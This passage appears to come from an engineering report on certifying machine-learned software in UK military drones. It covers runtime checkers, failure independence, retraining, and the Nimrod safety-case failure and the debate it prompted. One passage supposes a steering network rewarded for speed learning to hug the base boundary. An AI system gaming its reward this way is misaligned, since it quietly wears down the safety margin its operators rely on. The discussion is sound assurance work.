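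The MAA's treatment of 3D-printed parts shows why it is cautious about testing. Under Issue 3 of its certification manual, a manufacturer can either qualify its material and process, which takes 100 to 300 test pieces for each material, or test every finished part to its ultimate load, the highest load the design must withstand. A bracket that survives this test will normally carry smaller loads too. No such test exists for a network, because a detector that finds a cable in heavy rain may still miss a crane in sunshine.

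### Lighter scrutiny for some uncrewed aircraft

Small uncrewed aircraft may not need a type certificate. The MAA matches its scrutiny to the risk to other people, the aircraft's technical characteristics and its intended use. For aircraft in its middle category, "Specific", it accepts a risk assessment method from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The aids it names for certified aircraft are also relevant here, but the MAA recommends contacting it early to agree an approach instead of requesting a review item.

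If the parts-carrying aircraft weighs 5 kilograms and flies over an empty range, failing to detect a mast would probably destroy only the aircraft. If it weighs 150 kilograms and crosses a busy air base, the same failure could kill someone. The second operation therefore needs much stronger evidence, even though the network and its miss rate are the same. A supplier can start with the first operation, which needs less evidence.

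The Military Aviation Authority (2026) lists proportionate regulation among its aims in its 2026/27 programme of work. It must balance this against the Secretary of State's policy that, where the armed forces are exempt from civil safety legislation, the Ministry's own rules must produce results at least as good, so far as is reasonably practicable.

### How a monitor bounds a network

Suppose the supplier adds a second network that steers the aircraft, which must never leave the air base. A monitor could work like this:

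1. The steering network proposes a speed and direction.
2. A conventional program, the checker, calculates where the aircraft could stop if it followed the proposal until the next check.
3. If that point is inside the boundary, the autopilot follows the proposal. Otherwise the checker blocks it, and a fallback program brings the aircraft to a hover.
4. The network regains control only when it proposes a path away from the boundary. After three blocked proposals in a minute, the fallback flies the aircraft home along a fixed route.

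The checker has to intervene early enough for the fallback to work. At 15 metres per second, the aircraft needs 22.5 metres to brake. If the checker runs ten times a second and the autopilot takes another 0.2 seconds to start braking, the aircraft can travel 4.5 metres before braking begins. With a position error of up to 3 metres, the checker must act at least 30 metres from the boundary.

The steering network could now produce random numbers and the aircraft would still stay inside the base, as long as the checker, position source, autopilot and brakes worked. Engineers can write detailed requirements for the checker, trace them to its code and test them in the usual way. Under the guidance in 00-56, an element that is an unavoidable single point of failure needs the integrity level of the worst hazard it can cause. With the checker in place, the network is no longer a single point of failure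 for leaving the base, so it may need only a lower level, such as DO-178C's Level D, which a trained network can meet.

A checker can also intervene too often. If it wrongly blocks one proposal in 10,000 and receives ten a second, it interrupts the flight between three and four times an hour. Each interruption uses battery, and hovering may be dangerous if another aircraft is approaching. The supplier can relax the limit to reduce false alarms, but this also reduces the safety margin.

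The monitor protects only against breaches of the limits it checks. If the network produced random numbers, the monitor would keep the aircraft inside the base but would not stop it from hitting a crane.

### When the monitor fails with the network

When the Ministry of Defence asks in 00-56 for evidence that two elements fail independently, it particularly wants to rule out *common-cause* failures, in which one event disables both elements, and *common-mode* failures, in which both fail in the same way.

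The steering network and the checker can fail together if they rely on the same equipment or data, even if different teams wrote them. If both get the aircraft's position from one satellite receiver, an enemy who sends the receiver false signals can make both place the aircraft in the middle of the base while it flies over the boundary. The fallback would also hover in the wrong place. A shared power supply, processor or map of the boundary could also make both fail.

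The supplier therefore has to trace every input to its source. It might give the checker a separate position estimate from radio beacons on the ground, and put the checker on its own processor and battery. The guidance in 00-56 gives an example of diversity in which a satellite receiver and an inertial navigation system send their data over the same line, one as an analogue signal and the other as digital. That helps against a fault that affects only one kind of signal, but a cut line would stop both.

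### What a simple checker cannot judge

A monitor works well for steering because engineers can state the limit in a few lines of arithmetic. It is much harder to build one for the obstacle detector. A checker can confirm the detector's report that the way is clear only by looking for obstacles itself, and suppliers use networks because that task is difficult to program. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite perception in poor visibility as one problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

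Partial checks are possible:

| Check on "nothing ahead" | What it might catch | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laser rangefinder | A grey mast against a grey cloud | A thin, wet cable |
| Map of known obstacles | A mast that has stood there for years | A crane that arrived this morning |
| Comparison with earlier frames | A mast that disappears between two frames | An object that the network never detected |
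| Second network, trained on other pictures | Some errors peculiar to the main network | Objects missing from both sets of pictures |

The rangefinder is the strongest of these checks because it measures distance in a different way. The second network is the most attractive because it can look for everything the main network does, but its independence is the hardest to show.

The checks also work better on false reports, which only make the aircraft stop, than on missed masts, which cause collisions. If the detector reports a mast 40 metres ahead, the rangefinder can be pointed at that spot, but if the detector reports nothing, the rangefinder has to search the whole flight path.

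The Ministry of Defence's *DEF STAN 00-056 Part 01* requires the supplier to identify any observable signs that could trigger a protective measure. For the boundary, the sign is the remaining distance to it. A missed crane may produce no sign, because the network's confidence can be as high when it misses a crane as when the sky is empty.

When a supplier cannot check the software's answer, it can restrict the operation so that a wrong answer does less harm. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft travels 2.5 metres during the half-second reaction time and another 2.5 metres while braking. A simple proximity sensor with a range of 10 metres could therefore stop it before it hit a crane, although perhaps not a cable. Each delivery takes about three times as long at this speed.

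### Retraining after clearance

Suppose the detector enters service and starts missing a new type of crane. The supplier adds pictures of the crane to the training data and retrains the network. The program code has not changed, but almost every weight has, and any of the detector's outputs could be different.

00-56 treats this as a change to the product. The Ministry of Defence requires the supplier to assess the change's effect on safety, update the hazard analysis and keep the safety case valid. The records must identify the configuration of each item delivered, which for a network includes the version of its weights. The supplier must also plan, so far as is reasonably practicable, how to revert to the previous version if the new one causes problems.

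*Regression testing* checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. A network's overall score can improve even though the network has begun to miss things it used to detect. If the old detector missed 50 of 5,000 obstacles and the new one misses 40, those 40 may all be obstacles that the old one detected. The supplier therefore has to compare the two versions obstacle by obstacle and find out whether the new misses have something in common. As in the original verification, it also needs some pictures that the developers have not seen.

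For certified aircraft, the scale of the review depends on whether the change is *major*, meaning it has an appreciable effect on airworthiness. A supplier would struggle to call retraining the detector minor if the detector were the main protection against collisions. Retraining the steering network would be easier to call minor, provided that the monitor enforced every limit that mattered. In Issue 3 of its certification manual, the MAA gave four months as the minimum between receiving the full compliance argument and issuing a certificate. If a change needed that process, a team that had retrained a network to recognise camouflage netting would have to wait at least that long for a certificate, even if the retraining took only a night.

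The Ministry recognises that some suppliers now update software very quickly, and says this calls for more emphasis on preserving safety. Installing an update automatically can save time, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence supports using the new weights.

### Watching a network in service

A safety case can go out of date even if the network does not change. In its guidance on how integrity declines over time, the Ministry of Defence gives the example of new buildings making a terrain database wrong. New cranes or a different paint scheme could similarly make the detector less reliable.

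Suppliers with a support contract must collect safety data and compare it with the predictions in the safety case. 00-56 cannot oblige the Ministry to hand over that data, so the contract has to provide for it. The Ministry warns that autonomous systems may show unexpected behaviour because of their design. Engineers have to analyse each instance and decide whether the behaviour is harmless or evidence against the safety case.

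The most important failures are the hardest to record. If the detector misses a mast and the aircraft happens to pass beside it, the log shows an uneventful flight. The supplier could record every disagreement between the detector and the rangefinder. To look for obstacles that both missed, it could also ask people to review a random sample of the pictures in which both reported nothing.

### Why adaptive systems remain hard to certify

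A network that keeps learning in flight becomes a new version that has not been through any of these reviews. If the networks on 50 aircraft each learn from their own flights, the operator soon has 50 different detectors, and the tests on the original no longer fully apply to any of them. The Military Aviation Authority warns that adaptive systems with safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them.

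The regulator does not rule them out. For uncrewed aircraft without a type certificate, it says such a system would probably leave an assurance deficit, which the supplier might offset with a safety net, a manual override, a kill switch or limits on where the aircraft flies. These measures differ in strength. The boundary checker works however much the steering network changes, because it does not depend on the network's behaviour. An override relies on a person noticing the problem in time. If the operator takes two seconds to react, an aircraft flying at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres before it starts to brake. A kill switch that cuts the motors makes the aircraft fall, which endangers anyone below.

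Even a sound checker needs reassessment if the network adapts. A steering network rewarded for fast deliveries may learn to fly close to the boundary all the time. The checker would then have to intervene far more often than its designers expected, giving a rare fault in it many more chances to take effect.

### What the MAA has made public about clearances

In its two notices, the MAA names no military aircraft that it has cleared with a learned component, even in a minor role, and describes no trials. Its advice on "early applications" suggests that in October 2025 it still considered such projects to be at an early stage.

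The MAA may still have cleared machine-learned software, because a review item is a record between the applicant and the regulator that outsiders may never see. An announcement that an aircraft "uses AI" would not show that it had, since the AI might only sort photographs for an analyst after landing, which has no influence on the flight.

To serve as a precedent, a published case would have to describe the function, the effects of its failure, the other safeguards for people and the evidence the MAA accepted. The published account of Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function provides most of this for a civil aircraft. The MAA's notices contain no comparable example, so a British supplier has to begin by asking the MAA what it would accept.

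## How weak safety arguments pass review, and what catches them

If a supplier has no standard to cite when it argues its case to the MAA, it depends on someone reading the argument closely. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, finished the year before, had rated the fire risk as tolerable. The people who signed off the manufacturer's part of that case had not read it carefully, and some had not read it at all.

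### The Nimrod safety case

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, which reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and met a very hot air pipe. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, there was at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft failed. The danger had been in the design for years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the pipe in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an air-conditioning unit in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

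The safety case was the best chance to find the problem. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, the Ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The MAA's manual lists claims in the case that were wrong:

| What the safety case said | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the pipe | The area had neither |
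| The pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the pipework had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

People without training in logic could have found these errors. A mechanic could have pointed out that there was no fire extinguisher, and the Ministry's records showed the leaks. But the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part in preparing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. The complete version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

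*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary of how the safety case gained approval. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry's team also signed it off, after giving the project to a fairly junior person and failing to appoint a proper independent safety auditor. The team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as tolerable.

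Haddon-Cave attributes much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted the Ministry to write them itself instead of outsourcing them to industry, give operators and maintainers a major role, and make the documents short, proportionate and easy to understand. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", to remind people that they were managing risks and should not assume safety. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he repeats the definition he proposed for 00-56: "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP."

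The Ministry did not adopt that definition. Standard 00-56 still calls for a "compelling" case that a system is safe, and the contractor still assembles it. But in military aviation, the MAA now expects the operator to own the safety case for the whole aircraft. This division of work makes sense for a learned component, because only the supplier knows how it trained the network, while knowledge of where cranes appear and how often the lens gets dirty lies with the squadron.

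### Arguments written backwards from the conclusion

The Nimrod team's assumption is an example of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, opposed a safety case regime for the United States in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She summarised her reasons in a mailing-list post, *NYTimes* (2014), and put confirmation bias first. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is, and a reviewer reading the argument is prone to the same bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

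Haddon-Cave saw the same thing in military safety cases, which he called self-fulfilling prophecies. He warned that diagrams can make it worse. The top box in a GSN diagram contains the claim that the system is safe, and everything below it is meant to support that claim. He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

Supporters of safety cases mostly accept the diagnosis but disagree about what follows from it. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who helped develop the UK's offshore safety case regime, replies that this problem is why the UK and Australia have their regulators rigorously challenge each offshore case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a process in which developers look for ways the system may be unsafe. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby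 recommends that several reviewers with different points of view examine the case vigorously.

These remedies are sensible, but each depends on someone who wants to find a problem. The Nimrod project nominally had an independent adviser, who made no difference. Prescriptive checklists don't remove the bias either, because an engineer can fill one in assuming the answer is yes, but they do stop the engineer from choosing which questions to answer.

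### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Leveson's other main complaint is that supporters have not shown that safety cases work. Few studies have compared them objectively with other approaches. Civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry, relies on prescriptive regulation. She also wrote in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.

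Wilkinson objects that she gave no source for the offshore claim and that the published North Sea data do not support it. Even a sound figure would be weak evidence about regulation, since drilling for oil is a different activity from flying airliners. He agrees that rigorous studies are scarce, and says they are hard to do because major accidents are rare, many things influence them, and nobody can count the accidents that a safety case prevented.

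His best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the UK regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, partly because some had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The evidence comes mostly from people's perceptions, and it supports the claim that the exercise can be useful, but not that it reduces deaths.

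In 2013, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues compared assurance cases and prescriptive software certification more directly. They worked out how each approach would provide assurance for the software in an aircraft's wheel brakes, and concluded that the two can complement each other. Because they compared the approaches on paper, the study cannot show which one leads to fewer accidents.

Rushby acknowledges that prescriptive standards have a good record. By 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. That is a large exception. In the Warsaw accident, for example, the braking software did what its requirements said. Rushby also points out that DO-178C does not explain why its objectives should produce safe software. The standard clearly works for the aircraft that the industry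 has been building, but without knowing why, nobody can be sure it will work for something new.

Tracy White, another engineer on Leveson's mailing list, made a similar point from experience in defence. People accustomed to prescriptive standards would argue that a system was safe because they had done tasks X, Y and Z, without explaining why those tasks were enough for that system. A safety case can contain the same tasks, but it must also explain why they are enough.

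### Two reviewers and 29 fallacies

Requiring an explanation helps only if reviewers notice when it is bad. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined how common bad reasoning was in three published safety arguments. They chose arguments that people outside the field could follow. Two concerned European air traffic control, and the third concerned an underground radioactive waste store in Switzerland. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked any reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

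| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Air traffic control across Europe | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The last column follows from the other three, except that the reviewers later withdrew one of A's findings on the waste store.

In the first case, the most common fault was evidence that did not support its claim. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of a pilot training course was valid, but three of the four supporting statements were only that various parts of the course had been specified. In the third case, the argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. It did not cover what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another.

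It is worrying that the reviewers found so few of the same faults. This is partly because the first case repeated one poor inference many times and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But even excluding that category of fallacy, A found ten faults and B found three, with none in common. Two contractors with equally good arguments could therefore get different verdicts depending on who read them.

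Greenwell and colleagues examined only the form of the arguments, so a fallacy did not mean that the airspace was dangerous. Both air traffic cases were also preliminary. The study had only two reviewers and did not try to make them consistent, so it cannot show how much trained assessors usually disagree. It does give a good reason to use more than one assessor. It also shows that a safety argument can be good, since both reviewers found the one for the waste store the most convincing.

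Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with older lists from philosophy to make a checklist of 33 fallacies. Several apply directly to the obstacle detector. *Unrepresentative sample* covers test pictures that all came from one air base. *Oversimplification* means relying on a model, such as a smoke simulator, without showing that it matches reality. *Pseudo-precision* would cover reporting a miss rate of 0.4871% from a few hundred trials.

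### Who can judge the argument?

A regulator that accepts any form of safety argument needs people who can judge all of them. Leveson doubts there are enough such people and says she could not do the job well herself. In her 2014 figures, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, and the UK had roughly one inspector per rig. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She expected a safety case regime with so few inspectors to end up with no effective oversight.

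She also describes a European regulator who accepted calculated failure probabilities because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. An assessor would be in the same position if they accepted a miss rate of 1 in 100 for a network without being able to judge the trials behind it.

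Wilkinson proposes investing in the regulator, as the UK and Australia did for the offshore industry. Rushby is less sure that this is enough. His largest concern about safety cases is that a custom argument may have no readers besides its developers and the certifying authority, whereas a whole industry scrutinises a standard like DO-178C. He therefore recommends that most suppliers adapt a template that many experts have already critically reviewed.

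A template saves the assessor from judging the structure of every argument from scratch. But the MAA's manual, drawing on an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, says people should worry when all the safety cases in a field start to look the same. The supplier may be forcing its system to fit the template and leaving out whatever doesn't fit.

### What changes when the component is learned

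The shortage of qualified assessors matters more for learned software. To review the obstacle detector's argument, an assessor has to understand hazard analysis, statistics, neural network training and how the aircraft flies. Few people know all four, so the Ministry would probably need a team. Kelly says that organisations recognise the skill of writing a safety case but overlook the skill of criticising one, and lists this as a separate trap.

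The supplier also has more opportunities for confirmation bias, because it chooses the pictures, the measure of success, the network and when to stop testing. Each choice can have a plausible reason and still favour the result the supplier wants. If it discards 12 difficult pictures as "unrealistic" after the network fails on them, the log may contain a reasonable explanation for every one.

Assessors also have less experience with safety arguments for machine-learned software. For conventional flight software, they can compare a new argument with decades of earlier ones. AMLAS is closest to the widely reviewed template that Rushby wants, but suppliers have used it for only a few years.

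The comparison with prescription is much weaker for learned software. Leveson prefers rules based on historical precedent, but learned aviation software has hardly any. The excellent record of airliners was achieved with conventional code. Vidot and colleagues expected aviation regulations to need no change for networks trained before installation, but found that the standards for meeting them gave too little guidance to demonstrate compliance fully. A new prescriptive standard would also start without a record. Wilkinson adds that prescription suits a fleet of similar machines under one operator, such as the American nuclear submarines Leveson used as an example. Learned components vary much more, from hand detectors to steering networks.

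A frozen network is also easier for a sceptical reviewer to test than an aircraft. Checking the Nimrod's safety case meant inspecting an ageing aircraft, but an assessor with a copy of the detector can photograph the cranes at another air base and have results the same day. If the network misses several, the claim fails, however good the training was. The contract has to give the assessor that access, because it is hard to obtain later, as the Chinook Mk3 showed.

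### Audit, counter-evidence and open gaps

Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. He quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The contractor's auditor under 00-56 has a similar limitation. The separate technical evaluation under 00-55 and the Ministry's own auditor can look deeper, but Part 1 provides for that auditor only "if one is appointed". That condition is uncomfortable because the failure to appoint a proper auditor was one of the Nimrod findings.

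An auditor can check the substance of a safety argument with modest work. Suppose 2% of the labels on the detector's test pictures are wrong. If the auditor checks 150 pictures chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The auditor could also check that the camera on the aircraft has the serial number given in the report. The Nimrod safety case would have failed this kind of check as soon as the auditor found a fire extinguisher missing.

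The search for *counter-evidence*, which 00-56 requires, would have helped too. The safety case contained a claim of one coupling leak in a million hours while engineers were repairing a leak every fortnight. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave says should have been a "wake up call". Nobody used these facts to challenge the argument. To make it harder to explain away the detector's misses, the supplier could write down in advance what would refute each claim, such as two missed masts in a month, and name the person who has to reopen the case when that happens.

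A record of *assurance deficits*, the gaps in information that weaken a claim, lets a reviewer see what the supplier does not know. BAE Systems' reports on the Nimrod marked hazards as open, but the safety case still passed because the people at the meeting had not read the reports. The number of open items, and the worst of them, should therefore be on the first page of the report that the accountable person signs. A stricter rule would bar anyone from accepting the case until a named person has closed each serious gap or accepted it in writing.

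The Ministry could also measure how good its reviewers are by planting mistakes. Suppose it hides ten in a copy of the detector's safety case, and a review team finds six of them along with nine genuine ones. If genuine mistakes are as hard to find as planted ones, the team catches about 60%, so the case probably contained about 15 genuine mistakes, of which about six remain. The Ministry could use the same test to check whether a language model would be useful as an extra reviewer. It would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to every sentence would find all ten planted mistakes.

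### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Adelard's templates include *defeaters*, reasons why a claim may not hold. Rushby compares them to hazards, because reviewers can search an argument systematically for reasons it could be wrong, just as engineers search a system for ways it could cause harm. Assurance 2.0, a method he developed with Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, requires this search as part of the case. The developers record each defeater and how they dealt with it, so later reviewers can see whether anyone looked for defeaters and do not have to repeat the work.

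Suppose the supplier claims that the detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 100 in service, and supports this with 300 successful approaches. Its record might contain the following (the entries are invented):

| Defeater | Response | State |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanic saw the aircraft pass close to a mast, and the log contains no alert | Recover the video and run the network on it again | Open |
| Aircraft in service have a coated lens, and the test camera did not | Repeat 60 approaches with the coated lens and compare the results | Answered |
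| The verifiers stored their pictures where the developers could see them | Discard the pictures and take new ones | Answered, at a cost of three weeks |
| Contractors may bring in a type of crane that nobody has photographed | Require the base to report new cranes, and rely on the rangefinder until tests are complete | Partly answered |

The first entry would be most useful to a reviewer because it could show that the claim is false. A record may have no such entries because the detector is excellent or because nobody asked the mechanics.

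Assurance 2.0 also allows a *countercase*, a complete argument for the opposite conclusion. One engineer would use the same evidence to try to show that the detector is not safe enough, and would be as free as the first team to choose the argument's structure. Confirmation bias then becomes useful, because that engineer is looking for weaknesses that the first team is inclined to overlook. A countercase costs extra, so a supplier might reserve it for the claims that carry the most risk.

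Rushby's most demanding proposal concerns the reasoning between claims. He wants every such step to be *deductive*, which means that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one has to be true as well. All remaining doubt then concerns the evidence at the bottom of the argument. Consider this step for the aircraft:

- The detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 100.
- The rangefinder misses at most 1 obstacle in 100.
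- Therefore, both miss the same obstacle at most once in 10,000.

The conclusion follows only if the detector and the rangefinder fail independently, but the argument looks reasonable, and a reviewer in a hurry might accept it. To make the step deductive, the supplier has to replace the second claim with a stronger one, that the rangefinder misses at most 1 in 100 of the obstacles the detector misses. That claim needs its own evidence, probably from tests with thin, wet cables. Rushby acknowledged that the proposal was radical and that nobody yet knew whether it was feasible in practice. For a claim such as "the pictures represent the air base", a fully deductive argument may just move the judgement into one very broad statement at the bottom of the argument.

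In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no plausible new information would overturn the conclusion. They assess a case from four perspectives. They first check whether its logic is sound, and only then assess probabilities, because a high probability is worthless if the argument is unsound. Reviewers then examine the defeaters, which are possible reasons the case could be wrong, and finally any doubts that remain.

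For the detector, those last doubts would include whether it can detect obstacles unlike any in the tests. The accountable person has to read the safety case before deciding whether to accept those doubts.
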